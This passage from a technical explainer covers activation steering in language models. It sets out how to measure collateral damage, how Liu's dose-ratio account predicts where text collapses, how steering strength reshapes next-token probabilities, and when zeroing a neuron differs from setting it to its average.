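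All four measures got worse, but none of the values marks the point where the text becomes incoherent. At strength 10, top-1 agreement was 0.72, meaning the model's first choice changed at 28% of positions, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the reply with an amplified helpful feature to the original in 62.5% of comparisons. At strength 20, agreement was only 12 points lower, at 0.60, but GPT-4o preferred the steered reply in only 17.5% of comparisons, and the outputs were often incoherent. A user who didn't read the answers could easily mistake 0.60 for a mild side effect.

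A low value doesn't prove damage either. If agreement is 0.72 and changes are independent, ten consecutive tokens will all stay the same only about 4% of the time, so even a good steered answer soon diverges from the unsteered one. Cosine similarity falls with the intended effect as well as with unwanted ones. The entropy change is an absolute value, so it rises whether the model's predictions become overconfident or uncertain.

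Readers comparing such panels should also check whether a higher value on each measure means a larger or smaller effect. Zeng and colleagues report that doubling the strength multiplied "cosine similarity" by 2.08, although the cosine itself fell. The factor of 2.08 is consistent with a change in 1 minus the cosine, which measures distance from no change.

### Scores from a judging model

A second language model can grade each answer against a written scale. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate coherence from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means random words or a reply that doesn't engage with the prompt, 2 means some relevant ideas are still discernible, and 5 means a clear, well-ordered answer. This grading can catch the scrambled egg recipe that passes the bigram ratio test.

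A coherence judge may still pass an answer that gives the wrong cooking time, sometimes because its prompt allows it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces a widely used prompt for scoring coherence from 0 to 100. The instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 but also define 100 as an answer without hallucinations, so judges may well treat invented facts inconsistently.

It helps to score fluency and relevance separately, because a single score would blur the difference between a fluent answer that ignores the prompt and a garbled one that addresses it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* separates language quality, relevance to the instruction, and expression of the target concept. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also scores relevance separately from coherence, and found that steered models often lost track of the user's prompt and produced only the steered behaviour.

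Sprejer and colleagues adapted their scale from an earlier one whose automatic scores had correlated strongly with human ratings, but they did not check their own judge against human ratings. A user can do a small check of this kind by grading twenty answers by hand, without knowing which were steered, and comparing the grades with the judge's.

Another way to detect a change of topic is to measure how similar in meaning the steered and unsteered answers are. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) used BERTScore for this after its four main measures missed topic changes in text steered for verb tense. The similarity score averaged 0.56 when the model wrote a sentence of its own choice and 0.77 when it changed the tense of a given sentence, so open-ended prompts are better for exposing drift. The score would probably fall only slightly if steering swapped "ten" for "forty",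 because the two answers would share nearly all their words.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

Testing whether a steered model still gets facts right requires questions with known answers. These usually come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to abstract algebra. A fall in accuracy on subjects unrelated to the steered concept is direct evidence of an off-target effect.

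Stable accuracy is much weaker evidence that steering has done no harm. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, toward various personas. Except for a persona that hallucinates, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal even at strengths where the models' free text had become incoherent. The scoring method matters because a model's probabilities for the letters A to D can stay sharp while its free text becomes incoherent (see the section on set size and tokens). Perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence in that study either.

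Asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers makes the test more demanding. Sprejer and colleagues did this with 171 MMLU questions, three per subject. They counted a reply without a readable answer tag as wrong, so their accuracy score falls both when the model loses knowledge and when it fails to format its answer. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports the same problem on a maths benchmark, where scores fluctuated with the format of the answer although the model often had the right number. It is more useful to count right answers, wrong answers and replies with no readable answer separately.

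In Sprejer and colleagues' data, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.30. Replies with a coherence score near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while replies that scored 5 were right 70–90% of the time. They conclude that incoherence directly predicts a loss of reasoning ability. This is true on average, but coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy between replies, so neither measure can replace the other. Counting missing tags as errors will also have raised the correlation somewhat.

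### Counting collateral change inside the model

All of these tests depend on the prompts a user thinks to include. Another approach is to measure how much else changes inside the model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steered 300 SAE features in each of four models by adding the feature's direction at the last token of a text. The texts included some where the feature was naturally strong, some where it was weak or absent, and some chosen at random.

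For each text i, Duan recorded the change in the model's raw next-token scores as a vector, Δℓᵢ. Let m be the average of these vectors over n texts. Stability measures whether steering does the same thing everywhere:

signed stability = (1/n) × Σ cos(Δℓᵢ, m)

absolute stability = (1/n) × Σ |cos(Δℓᵢ, m)|

Suppose a feature raises the scores of sea words in three texts and lowers them by the same amounts in a fourth. The signed stability is 0.5, but the absolute stability is 1 because all four changes lie along one line. Clamping can cause such reversals, which is why Duan added to activations instead. Anyone testing a clamp should therefore report the signed stability.

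Collateral spread counts the features that move at a later layer. Duan followed a fixed panel of frequently active ones there, and counted a feature as moved if its activation changed by more than 0.05:

C = average number of panel features that moved

E = average length of Δℓᵢ

collateral per effect = C / (E + ε)

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. If steering moved 12 panel features and the average effect had length 4, the collateral would be 3 features per unit of effect. Dividing by E keeps a feature from getting a low collateral score merely because steering it has almost no effect.

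Dividing collateral by effect still doesn't make different strengths comparable. For one group of GPT-2-small features, doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 raised the collateral per effect from 0.76 to 1.71. This is likely because the threshold is fixed at 0.05, so many changes just below it pass when they double. The values can't be compared between models either, because the panels and score scales differ.

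The groups of features that Duan compared had average absolute stabilities between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2-small, but only about 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same addition therefore changed the next-token scores in quite different directions from one text to another. The section on changes in unrelated behaviour covers how well Duan could predict such results before steering.

These measures need access to the activations and an SAE for a later layer, so someone using only a website can't compute them. They also count changes in features without showing which changes are harmful, and some will be changes the user wanted. They cover only a single next token, not a whole reply.

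### Traps in reading the results

Scores from small samples can vary widely by chance. An accuracy of 64% on 171 questions has a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, so a 5-point drop on one run may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues give no error bars for their win rates and describe fifty prompts per condition. With fifty comparisons, a 62.5% win rate would have a margin of about 13 points, so the range would include 50%. The actual number of comparisons must be different, because 62.5% of fifty isn't a whole number. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the results still depend on which prompts were chosen.

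Using the same questions with and without steering makes a loss much easier to detect. Suppose steering turns 20 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The net loss is 12 out of 171, or 7 percentage points. If steering made no difference, the gap between the two counts would typically be about √28, or 5.3, so a gap of 12 is fairly good evidence of harm. With two separate sets of 171 questions, a user could not have established a 7-point loss. After picking the best of eight strengths, a user should also retest that strength on fresh prompts, because its score was probably partly due to luck.

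Automatic checks can score collapsed text as a success. A program that measures sea imagery by counting sea words would give "the waves the waves the waves" a high score, and one that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help" would count gibberish as compliance. These examples are inferred from how such programs work, but *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) documents a related case, in which a strongly steered reply passed an automatic check on its verb tense although the steering had distorted its meaning. Scoring the target behaviour only on replies that a judge has rated coherent avoids most of these errors.

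A presence penalty can hide repetition, as noted in the section on default settings, so it would probably raise the distinct-bigram ratio of a model that is close to looping. This is inferred from how the penalty works and has not been measured. An easy test is to run the strongest setting once with the penalty and once without.

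## Choosing the clamp strength

A tool's slider rarely shows a sensible range of strengths to sweep. Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet give a rough guide in multiples of a feature's maximum activation. More recent work measures the push relative to the residual stream, so a user can estimate a range for a single neuron before reading any output.

### Multiples of a feature's maximum

Templeton and colleagues usually needed settings outside a feature's observed range to get a visible effect. Their examples include:

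| Feature | Setting (multiple of maximum) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Addition in code | 5 | Gave 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Errors in code | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without its bug |

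In the addition example, the steered model also generated an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The researchers wanted this mistake because it showed that the feature plays a part in how the model handles addition. A user who strengthened the feature for another reason would have received a wrong answer with a fluent explanation.

Settings of 3 to 10 worked in these examples, and a setting of around 100 typically produced endless repetition. The examples don't show where between 10 and 100 the text begins to fail. They are also individual demonstrations, so they don't provide failure rates across a range of settings. Some of the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt. With the error feature at −5, the model rewrote the faulty code correctly only after the researchers added the marker for a new line of code to the end of the prompt.

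Another weakness of measuring clamp strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation is that the same setting can produce pushes of very different sizes. Suppose two features have directions of the same length but maximum activations of 2 and 20. At a setting of 10, the second feature's push is ten times as large as the first's, and it may overwhelm the residual stream even if the first is harmless.

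### The dose ratio

Liu avoids this problem by comparing the push with the stream it enters. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Raising a neuron's activation by t changes the residual stream from r to r + tv, where v is the neuron's write direction. For a clamp from a to c, t is c − a. Liu calls t the dose.
2. Later layers normalise the stream, so its direction matters and its length doesn't. The useful quantity is therefore the cosine of the angle between the changed stream and v. This is the alignment. It is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when the stream points exactly along v.
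3. Before the push, r and v are almost at right angles for most neurons. The vectors r and tv then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the changed stream is the long side, with length √(|r|² + t²|v|²).
4. The alignment is the side along v divided by the long side: t|v| / √(|r|² + t²|v|²).
5. Dividing top and bottom by |r| leaves a formula with one variable:

B = |r| / |v|

g = t / B

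alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

The coherence budget B is the dose at which the push is as long as the stream. The dose ratio g is the push's length divided by the stream's length, the common unit suggested in the section on default settings for comparing tools.

| Dose ratio g | Turn toward v | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 56° | 0.83 |
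| 3 | 72° | 0.95 |

The alignment rises almost in proportion to the dose at first, then flattens because it can't exceed 1. Liu measured it in six models, and it matched the formula to two decimal places at every dose. This agreement confirms the geometry, including the right angle in step 3, but is not yet evidence about behaviour.

The budget B can be large. For the neuron Jones pushed in Qwen2.5-0.5B, B is about 312, so even Jones's largest push turned the stream by only about 7°.

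A few neurons already have some alignment with the stream before the push. If that starting alignment is k, the formula becomes

alignment = (k + g) / √(1 + 2kg + g²)

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B starts with an alignment of 0.36. A positive dose ratio of 0.5 would raise this to 0.68, whereas a neuron starting at zero would reach 0.45.

A raw activation value means little without the layer, because the budget grows with depth. The stream's length varies roughly tenfold across a model's layers, so a clamp that makes g equal to 1 in an early layer may give a g of only about 0.1 in a late one, if the write directions are equally long.

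### Where the text collapses

To find the point of collapse, Liu took 24 random neurons in each of six models and raised the dose until the distinct-bigram ratio fell below 0.30. Liu later tested two more models, and the average dose ratio at collapse was similar in seven of the eight. The alignments in the table follow from the formula.

| Model | Average g at collapse | Alignment at that g | Participation ratio |
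|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

The participation ratio is roughly the number of dimensions that share the stream's length. In Gemma-3-4B, a single dimension accounts for nearly all of that length. According to Liu, the dimensions that do most of the computation therefore hold only a small part of it, so a push that is small relative to the whole stream can overwhelm them. But the ratio doesn't predict the collapse point in general. Phi-3.5-mini has the next lowest ratio but collapses at about the same point as the Qwen models, and the correlation between the ratio and the collapse point across eight models was not statistically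 significant.

Individual neurons differ considerably from the average. In Llama-3.1-8B the standard deviation was 29% of the mean, or about 0.42, which means many neurons would collapse somewhere between about 1.0 and 1.9. The budget accounted for only 40% of the variation in Llama's collapse doses.

A floor of 0.30 is also very low. The invented twelve-word egg recipe that broke down into "the waves the waves" scored 0.45, so it would have counted as coherent. Some of Liu's Qwen outputs still used varied wording at large doses but drifted into boilerplate unrelated to the task. At a dose ratio of 1.46, the text has therefore already failed, and users should expect problems at much lower ratios.

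For Gemma, the right strength depends on whether the tool clamps neurons or adds a vector to the stream. When Liu clamped four Gemma-3-4B neurons to values as high as 80 in either direction, the alignment never exceeded 0.19 and the text stayed coherent, because the model rescales the MLP's output. Adding the write direction straight to the stream raised the alignment above 0.19, but the text collapsed near 0.30. Ramp Labs likewise found a larger Gemma 3 model far more sensitive than Qwen to added vectors. A custom vector for a Gemma model should therefore start at a much lower share of the stream than one for Llama or Qwen.

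### The window between too little and too much

Avoiding collapse isn't enough, because the push must also be strong enough to change the behaviour. Liu calls the alignment at which the behaviour changes the trigger and the alignment at which the text collapses the ceiling. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if

trigger < ceiling

The control window is the range between these two values. Liu acknowledges that the inequality is close to a definition of coherent control. The account is testable only if it can predict both values before anyone tries clamping the neuron.

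The clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. With a strong enough push, the model treats addition as multiplication, so the prompt "3+4=" leads to "3×4=12". A program can check the product exactly, without a judging model. The switch happens only when the push is negative, as discussed in the section on suppressing and amplifying. The table gives the size of the push without its sign. Its last column assumes an invented neuron with a write direction of length 0.5 in a stream of length 12, so B is 24.

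| Event | Alignment | Dose ratio g | Change in activation if B = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to multiplication, lower estimate | 0.30 | 0.31 | 7.5 |
| Switch to multiplication, upper estimate | 0.40 | 0.44 | 10.5 |
| Output starts to collapse | 0.75 | 1.13 | 27 |
| Average collapse for random Llama neurons | 0.83 | 1.46 | 35 |
| Collapse for this neuron | 0.84 | 1.55 | 37 |

The flip occurs at a dose near 0.31, and the average collapse occurs near 1.46, almost five times higher. The usable range is narrower, a factor of about 2.6, when measured from the upper estimate of the flip to the first signs of collapse.

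Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets. None caused the switch, and the model kept adding correctly. So the switch comes from the original neuron's direction, not from any disturbance of that size. That neuron produced multiplication even when the prompt contained worked examples of addition.

The trigger varies between behaviours. A neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches English answers to Chinese has a trigger of about 0.32. Several neurons lock a model's replies into a fixed template at about 0.6, including one in Qwen3.5-2B that makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible". An alignment of 0.6 corresponds to a dose ratio of 0.75, so if collapse occurs at the average point for Qwen3.5-2B, the window would be less than a factor of two wide.

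Some behaviours have no window. Liu scanned 1,200 neurons across eight layers of Llama for one that would turn prose answers into JSON and found none. A similar scan for one that would reverse the sort order also failed. The account applies to behaviours that switch from one state to another. Sea imagery in an egg recipe can probably increase gradually, so it may have no sharp trigger. The estimate of where the text collapses is still useful for that kind of steering.

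The trigger also depends on how much text the user reads. Liu tried thirteen doses of the multiplication neuron, and none of them produced the switch in the first six tokens of an answer. The product took eight tokens to appear, and larger doses didn't bring it forward. The language neuron behaved differently:

- At an alignment of 0.20, half the prompts had switched to Chinese only after 96 tokens.
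- At 0.28, half had switched at the first token.

A test that stops after ten tokens would miss the weaker setting's effect. At the ceiling, the language neuron's output was still in Chinese but had turned into repetition, so a program that checked only the language would have counted it as a success.

### How far to trust the estimate

Liu tested the account by predicting each held-out neuron's ceiling and whether it had a window, then raising the dose to check. Eleven of the fifteen window predictions were correct, but ten of the neurons had a window, so predicting one every time would have been correct for ten. Liu accepts that this gain is marginal and relies instead on the predicted ceilings, which were off by 0.14 on average (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23), or by about 0.07 excluding the final fifth of each model's layers.

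The alignment scale is compressed at the top, so an error of 0.14 there corresponds to a wide range of dose ratios. Around a predicted ceiling of 0.83, it covers alignments from 0.69 to 0.97, which correspond to dose ratios from about 0.95 to 4. An error of 0.07 corresponds to dose ratios from about 1.2 to 2.1. A user can use the estimate to choose where to begin a sweep, but still needs to run the sweep.

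The predicted ceilings tend to be too high, which is the riskier error. In Liu's table, the text collapsed earlier than predicted for ten of the fourteen neurons with a predicted ceiling, or nine after a later correction. The worst case was a neuron near the end of Qwen3-4B, where the text collapsed at about a quarter of the predicted dose. Late layers have large predicted budgets, so users could easily overestimate how much clamping they tolerate.

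The adjustments for model and depth also added little in this test. Predicting a ceiling of 0.82 for all twelve Qwen and Llama neurons would have given the same average error as Liu's individual predictions. For these families, assuming that collapse occurs near g = 1.4 is about as accurate as making a more elaborate prediction.

There are further reasons for caution. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the security company Palo Alto Networks. All fifteen neurons tested were connected with safety behaviour, unlike the topic neurons that people search for in an interactive tool. Liu counts even the four wrong verdicts as consistent with the account. Two of the misjudged neurons never affected the behaviour at any coherent dose, and Liu puts such cases in a separate category. A third had a weak effect that fell just short of the threshold for control. Liu had dismissed the fourth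 after testing it at one fixed strength, which turned out to be too high. The account also doesn't predict the trigger from the model's weights, and Liu tried to estimate it from the response to small doses but failed.

A neuron that does nothing at weak clamp settings may still have a strong effect at higher ones. For example, the multiplication neuron came last among 61 neurons that Liu ranked by how much an infinitesimal push would affect the choice of operation.

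### How added strength changes the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) study how each increase in steering strength changes the next-token probabilities. They steer by adding vectors to the residual stream, not by clamping neurons.

Their mathematical model leaves out most of a transformer. Each context has its own vector, and a single matrix turns that vector into a score for every token. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts that don't. Steering with strength α then changes the token's probability from p₀(z) to

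p(z) = p₀(z) × e^(αM(z)) / S

where S is the sum of p₀ × e^(αM) over all tokens and keeps the total at 1. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M and the average rises. Once the average passes a token's own M, that token begins to lose.

Here is an invented example with three possible next tokens. "Ten" has M = 0, "sea" has M = 2 and "waves" has M = 3.

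| Strength α | "ten" | "sea" | "waves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As α increases, the probability of "sea" rises, peaks near α = 1.7 and then falls, although "sea" belongs to the wanted concept. The probability of "waves" rises throughout, and "waves" eventually displaces all other tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall as "sea" does, and that tokens outside the wanted concept peak earlier than tokens within it. So over a range of strengths, the concept is becoming more likely and the probabilities haven't yet collapsed onto a few tokens.

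The strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt. If the same steering acts on a prompt about a walk on the beach, where the starting probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the probability of "sea" peaks near α = 0.8, about half the earlier value. A strength tuned on recipes could therefore be much too high for a text about the beach. The paper suggests adapting the strength to each prompt, but Monitor, Neuronpedia and Steer apply one setting to every prompt.

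The theory also describes the damage to general performance. The measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Near zero, its increase is

½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of M over the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, and the curve is flat there. The change in a token's probability does have such a term. Weak steering therefore buys a noticeable shift in word choice for very little damage, and the bargain gets worse as the strength rises. If a strength of 1 raised cross-entropy by 0.05, a strength of 2 would raise it by about 0.20, and the perplexity ratio would go from 1.05 to 1.22.

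The square law holds only for weak steering. As the strength increases in a real transformer, normalisation eventually makes the output depend only on the steering vector, so the cross-entropy levels off at a high value. This is the same limit as an alignment of 1 in Liu's account. The ScopeSAE figures in the previous section seem to lie between the two regimes. Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 multiplied the logarithm of the perplexity ratio by 2.3 to 3.1, whereas the square law would give 4.

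Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these shapes on eleven language models, from a small GPT-style network to models with several billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

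- The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and then fell, while a few kept rising.
- The share of completions that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve.
- Cross-entropy had a minimum at zero strength in every model and levelled off at large strengths.

The S-curve sometimes broke down because punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", so an oversteered model would probably repeat words like these.

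These results support the shapes of the curves, but the theory doesn't give the right number for a particular model and concept. It also assumes that each token belongs to one concept, which is false for real language, as the authors say.

The theory should fit strong clamps better than weak ones, because a clamp's push varies with the feature's natural activation a. When a feature is held at ten times its maximum, a can change the push by no more than a tenth, so the clamp acts almost like a constant addition. When it is held at half of an extreme value, as in Monitor's default, the push can vary widely or even reverse.

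### Features that tolerate a wider range

Some features are easier to set than others. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in which a fifth of the features must stay similar from one token to the next. The idea is that these features should represent the topic of a passage, which changes slowly, leaving the rest to represent grammar and word choice, which change at every token.

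They steered with thirty features, had Llama 3.3 70B grade the outputs for coherence and presence of the concept, and checked the grading manually. The steady features had a better trade-off between coherence and concept presence than ordinary SAE features, including those of the best SAE for the same model on Neuronpedia. The steady features also took effect at lower strengths and kept working at high ones. Ordinary features needed precise tuning because they had no effect below the right strength and failed above it.

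Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to what the features represent. Many ordinary features respond to a particular word or position, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Steering usually keeps a feature's activation high throughout the text. That is normal for a topic feature but not for a single-word feature, so the model tends to repeat the word. The explanation is plausible, but the training also changed the features in other ways, and the grades are averages over only thirty of them.

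Users of existing tools can apply this idea when choosing what to steer. A neuron whose example texts show activity across whole passages about the sea probably has a wider usable range than one that responds only to the word "sea", though this extrapolates from SAE features to neurons. By the same reasoning, the neuron in Llama's last layer that responds to "ab" would be a poor candidate, whatever its label.

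### Finding a usable strength

Monitor's default strength of 0.5 can't simply be looked up on Liu's scale. Neither Transluce nor Liu converts it into a dose ratio, and there seems to be no published conversion. For one neuron the formula would be

g = (s × q − a) / B

where s is the strength and q is the neuron's extreme value. With s = 0.5, q = 3.0, a = 0.1 and the invented budget of 24, g is about 0.06, a turn of only 3°. The default strengthens fifty neurons at once, so their combined push is larger (see the section on set size and tokens).

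Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a search in two stages. The first finds the largest strength that doesn't clearly degrade the output. The second looks below that strength for the setting that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. This search could be combined with Liu's scale and the test prompts from the previous section as follows.

1. **Estimate the budget.** Measure the stream's average length at the neuron's layer on ordinary text and divide it by the length of the write direction. Leave out the first token of each text, because its vector can be far longer than the others and would inflate the budget.
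2. **Choose the strengths.** For a Llama or Qwen model, try dose ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. With a budget of 24, these are activation changes of 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 10.8, 16.8, 24 and 36. For a vector added to a Gemma model, stay between about 0.03 and 0.3. On a website that doesn't show activations, start with a weak setting and double it until the text breaks.
3. **Find the upper limit.** Generate at least a hundred tokens for every prompt and read them. Take the highest strength at which all the answers are still readable, not the one at which the average score is acceptable, since prompts break at different points.
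4. **Find the lower limit.** Look for the weakest setting that has the intended effect on nearly all the prompts that invite it. Don't give up on a neuron because the first few settings do nothing.
5. **Add a small margin to the lower limit.** A setting that only just works will fail on some new prompts. Going much further costs more than it gains, because the damage grows faster than the strength.
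6. **Run the unrelated questions at the chosen setting.** Collapse sets an upper limit on the strength, but a wrong cooking time can appear well below it.

If the upper limit is below the lower one, no strength will work for that neuron. The user can then try the opposite sign, another neuron or an earlier layer. For neurons in the last tenth of the network, Liu found two cases where no strength changed the behaviour while keeping the output coherent, probably because too few layers remained for the clamp to take effect.

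## Choosing between suppressing and amplifying

Zeroing a neuron changes the residual stream by −av, where a is the activation that the input produced and v is the neuron's write direction. This removes only the neuron's own contribution, so nothing changes where the neuron was inactive. Amplification has no such limit, because the user can clamp the neuron to any value the tool allows.

The neuron's formula doesn't set a maximum activation either. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that the SiLU curve is close to a straight line for large positive inputs. The highest recorded activation therefore depends on which texts were collected.

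The invented neuron from the previous section has a coherence budget of 24. Zeroing an activation of 0.4 turns the stream by about 1°, and zeroing an activation of 3.0 turns it by about 7°. Clamping the neuron to 36 turns the stream by about 56°, which is roughly where Llama's text collapses. Zeroing one neuron is therefore unlikely to cause loops, but it can still do harm if later layers depend on the neuron's usual value.

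### When zero is an unusual value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model, even though it looks like "off". Later layers learned to work with whatever the neuron normally contributes. If that is a steady 2.0, they have rarely or never received a zero from it.

The usual alternative is to clamp the neuron to its average activation, m, on some reference texts. If the activation varies around m with variance σ², the average squared change in activation is

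zeroing: m² + σ²

replacing with the average: σ²

Zeroing a neuron and setting it to its average are identical edits when that average is 0. With an average of 2 and a variance of 0.25, the mean squared change in activation is 4.25 for zeroing and 0.25 for setting the neuron to its average. The choice therefore matters for neurons whose average is far from zero compared with their spread. For the Qwen neuron that Jones studied, which averaged 0.27, the two edits would differ by less than 0.1% of the residual stream's length.

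*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case involving a few enormous, nearly constant entries in the residual stream. In one model, setting them to zero made perplexity infinite, while setting them to their averages gave a normal 5.47. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes these entries, typically fewer than ten, as fixed biases. They aren't MLP neurons, so zeroing a neuron doesn't delete them directly, but they show that zeroing a value that hardly varies can do far more damage than setting it to its average.

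Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can remove information about the input that the model needed (deletion), or insert false information that makes the model treat the text as a different text or as a combination of signals that never occurred in training (spoofing). To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any damage beyond the best constant's must therefore come from spoofing.

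The test used GPT-2-small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as substituting the average. Most of the harm from both zeroing and averaging was therefore spoofing. These percentages probably don't carry over to a tool that clamps neurons, because the test covered only one task and the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are far larger than a neuron.

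In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation. This is probably because many units in such networks are at zero most of the time and rarely near their average. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common activation instead, which would work whether a unit is usually at zero or near its average.

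*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing activations with their average over a set of reference texts deletes what varies across those texts and keeps what they share. A user who wants to remove the concept of the sea from a model's answers would therefore do better to average over ordinary text, because an average over sea stories would preserve much of that concept. Monitor's slider can't set a whole group of neurons to their averages, because it multiplies every neuron's extreme value by the same number.

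### Neurons with a meaning at each end

For SAE features, zero is at least the bottom of the normal range. A neuron in a gated MLP can be strongly active in either direction. When the gate's input, g · z, is large and positive, the activation is approximately

(g · z)(u · z) = ¼ [ ((g + u) · z)² − ((g − u) · z)² ]

The neuron has two input weight vectors, g and u. A token whose vector z points along g + u gives a large positive activation, and one whose vector points along g − u gives a large negative one. Shabalin and Piotrowski report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) that these two directions are nearly at right angles. They therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign, with opposite write directions.

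A neuron's positive and negative activations can represent unrelated concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) shows a neuron whose activation reaches +2.76 on code with comparison and negation operators, and −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817". Zeroing this neuron would remove a signal about negation from the code and a signal about time from the sentence. Clamping it to −4 to suppress negation would add the time signal to every token.

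Monitor handles this with a polarity rule, which clamps each selected neuron only at tokens where its current activation has the sign chosen for that neuron. If the user zeroes the positive side of the neuron above, its activation stays at −4.53 in the sentence about 1817. A plain clamp to zero would have added 4.53v there, a bigger change than any the user wanted to make in the code.

The rule has a drawback when the user is strengthening a neuron. With a target of 1.5, the clamp adds 1.45v at a token where the activation is 0.05 and nothing at a token where it is −0.05, although the neuron was practically inactive at both. A neuron that hovers around zero may therefore be clamped at only about half the tokens, which would make the effect weaker and less consistent than the user would expect from the chosen strength.

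The direction in which a neuron is pushed matters for finding its effect as well as for avoiding side effects. Llama's multiplication neuron changes the operation only when pushed in the negative direction, so anyone who only tried amplifying it would have dismissed it. Liu warns that pushing a neuron in the direction that doesn't control a behaviour can still make the text collapse. One of Liu's neurons at first seemed to have no usable strength because the search had detected a collapse in the wrong direction.

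Equal pushes towards and away from v may not turn the stream equally far. For the Llama neuron with a starting alignment of 0.36, a dose ratio of 0.5 raises the alignment to 0.68, while a ratio of −0.5 lowers it to −0.15. Users should therefore measure the upper limit separately for each sign.

### A fixed clamp can do both at once

Suppose a user clamps a neuron to 2.0 to strengthen it, and its original activation is 0.4 on one token and 2.5 on another.

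| Operation | Token at 0.4 | Token at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 2.0 | 2.0 (gains 1.6v) | 2.0 (loses 0.5v) |
| Add 1.0 | 1.4 (gains 1.0v) | 3.5 (gains 1.0v) |
| One-sided clamp to 2.0 | 2.0 (gains 1.6v) | 2.5 (no change) |

The clamp amplifies the neuron at one token and suppresses it at the other. The neuron's activation rises by 0.55 on average, which hides the suppression. The clamp suppresses the neuron where it was most active, so a story already about the sea could become slightly less about it.

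Addition avoids this reversal, which is why Duan chose it, although later layers may still respond differently in different contexts.

Clamping a neuron above its natural maximum always raises its activation, but it brings the text closer to incoherence. Replacing the activation with its average can amplify a neuron that was meant to be suppressed, because it raises the activation wherever it was below average.

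### The coffee feature

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' steering results with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Their main example was a feature at layer 18 that responds to coffee and related words in English, German and Japanese. They describe the intervention as

new activation = f + s × f

where f is the feature's activation and s is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0 changes nothing, −1 removes the feature, and −2 reverses its sign. They call this clamping, but in this report's terms it is scaling.

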